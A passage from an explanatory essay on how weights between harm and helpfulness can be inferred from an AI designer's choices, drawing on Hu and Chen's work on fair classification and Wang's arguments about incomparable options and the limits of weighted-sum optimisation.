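If the designer doesn't publish any weights, outsiders can try to infer them from the outcome. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, do this for algorithms that decide who gets something valuable. They treat the decisions as if they maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, and work out which weights would make them optimal. At the optimum, moving a little of the resource from one person to another can't increase the weighted sum, so each person's weight must be inversely proportional to how much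 they would gain from a little more. If Ann would gain twice as much as Ben from another dollar of credit, her implied weight is half of his.

The same reasoning can test a company's claims. Suppose a company says that safety always comes first but chooses B when D is available. Its choice implies a w of at least 5/13, so it treats one harmful answer as no worse than failing to help 1,600 users. If it chooses A, it treats one harmful answer as no worse than failing to help 400 users. If it chooses C, no weights explain the choice, and the company may have used a safety floor instead.

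The weights implied by a decision are evidence about its effects but not about anyone's intentions. Hu and Chen prove that suitable weights exist for any set of decisions their model covers, including decisions made without weights in mind. Many sets of weights usually fit yes-or-no decisions equally well. The method also assumes that the system found the best outcome, so a badly trained system would appear to have strange weights.

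Hu and Chen also prove that tightening a common kind of fairness constraint, which limits the difference between two groups on some statistic, can make both groups worse off. This is a reason to be careful with rules meant to restrain designers, and a regulator who limits the weights should also check the resulting outcomes.

### When no weights seem right

The discussion so far has assumed that each person has weights, even if people disagree about them. Some philosophers think that some pairs of options are incomparable, meaning that neither option is better and the two aren't equally good. Wang uses Sartre's example of a student who must choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother.

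The usual evidence for incomparability is the small-improvement test. Suppose a designer can't decide between B and D. If the two were equally good, any improvement to B would make it the better option. But the designer may be just as undecided after B's helpfulness rises from 8 to 8.1. No single w describes this attitude, because a weighted sum always ranks one option higher or makes them tie, and any improvement breaks a tie.

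Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't recognise choices between incomparable options. Computing the Pareto front doesn't identify these choices either, because two options on the front may be incomparable, equally good, or clearly ranked. In self-driving cars, engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the resulting weights represent a defensible view of how to distribute risk.

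One reply, called epistemicism, is that the right weights exist and we just don't know them. Wang notes that this is a minority position and disagrees with it, because the student's choice would still be hard even if he knew exactly what each option would lead to. This argument seems plausible but isn't decisive, because the student could know all the consequences and still be uncertain how much each one matters.

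A more practical reply is to replace the single weight with a set of reasonable ones, and to call one option better only if it wins under all of them. If the reasonable values of w run from 0.3 to 0.6, B and D are incomparable, because they tie at 0.385 and each wins in part of the range. Improving B's helpfulness to 8.1 moves the tie only to 0.382, so they remain incomparable, as the test requires. The set still rules out A and C, since B beats both at every weight in the range. People who think no single weight is right can therefore still accept limits on the weights.

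Incomparability matters in practice even though the system has to do something and whatever it does implies some weights. Choosing D doesn't show that D was better, because the choice may have been arbitrary, like a coin toss. Wang accepts arbitrary choices in minor cases, such as whether to spend a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona. In serious cases, Wang thinks people should deliberate and may form a new preference as they do so, which current AI agents lack the autonomy to do.

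A company choosing between B and D can leave the decision to a person or committee that has to give reasons. Wang warns that human review isn't enough in many settings. A self-driving car selects a path many times a second and can't wait for human review, so someone has to pick one of the reasonable weights in advance.
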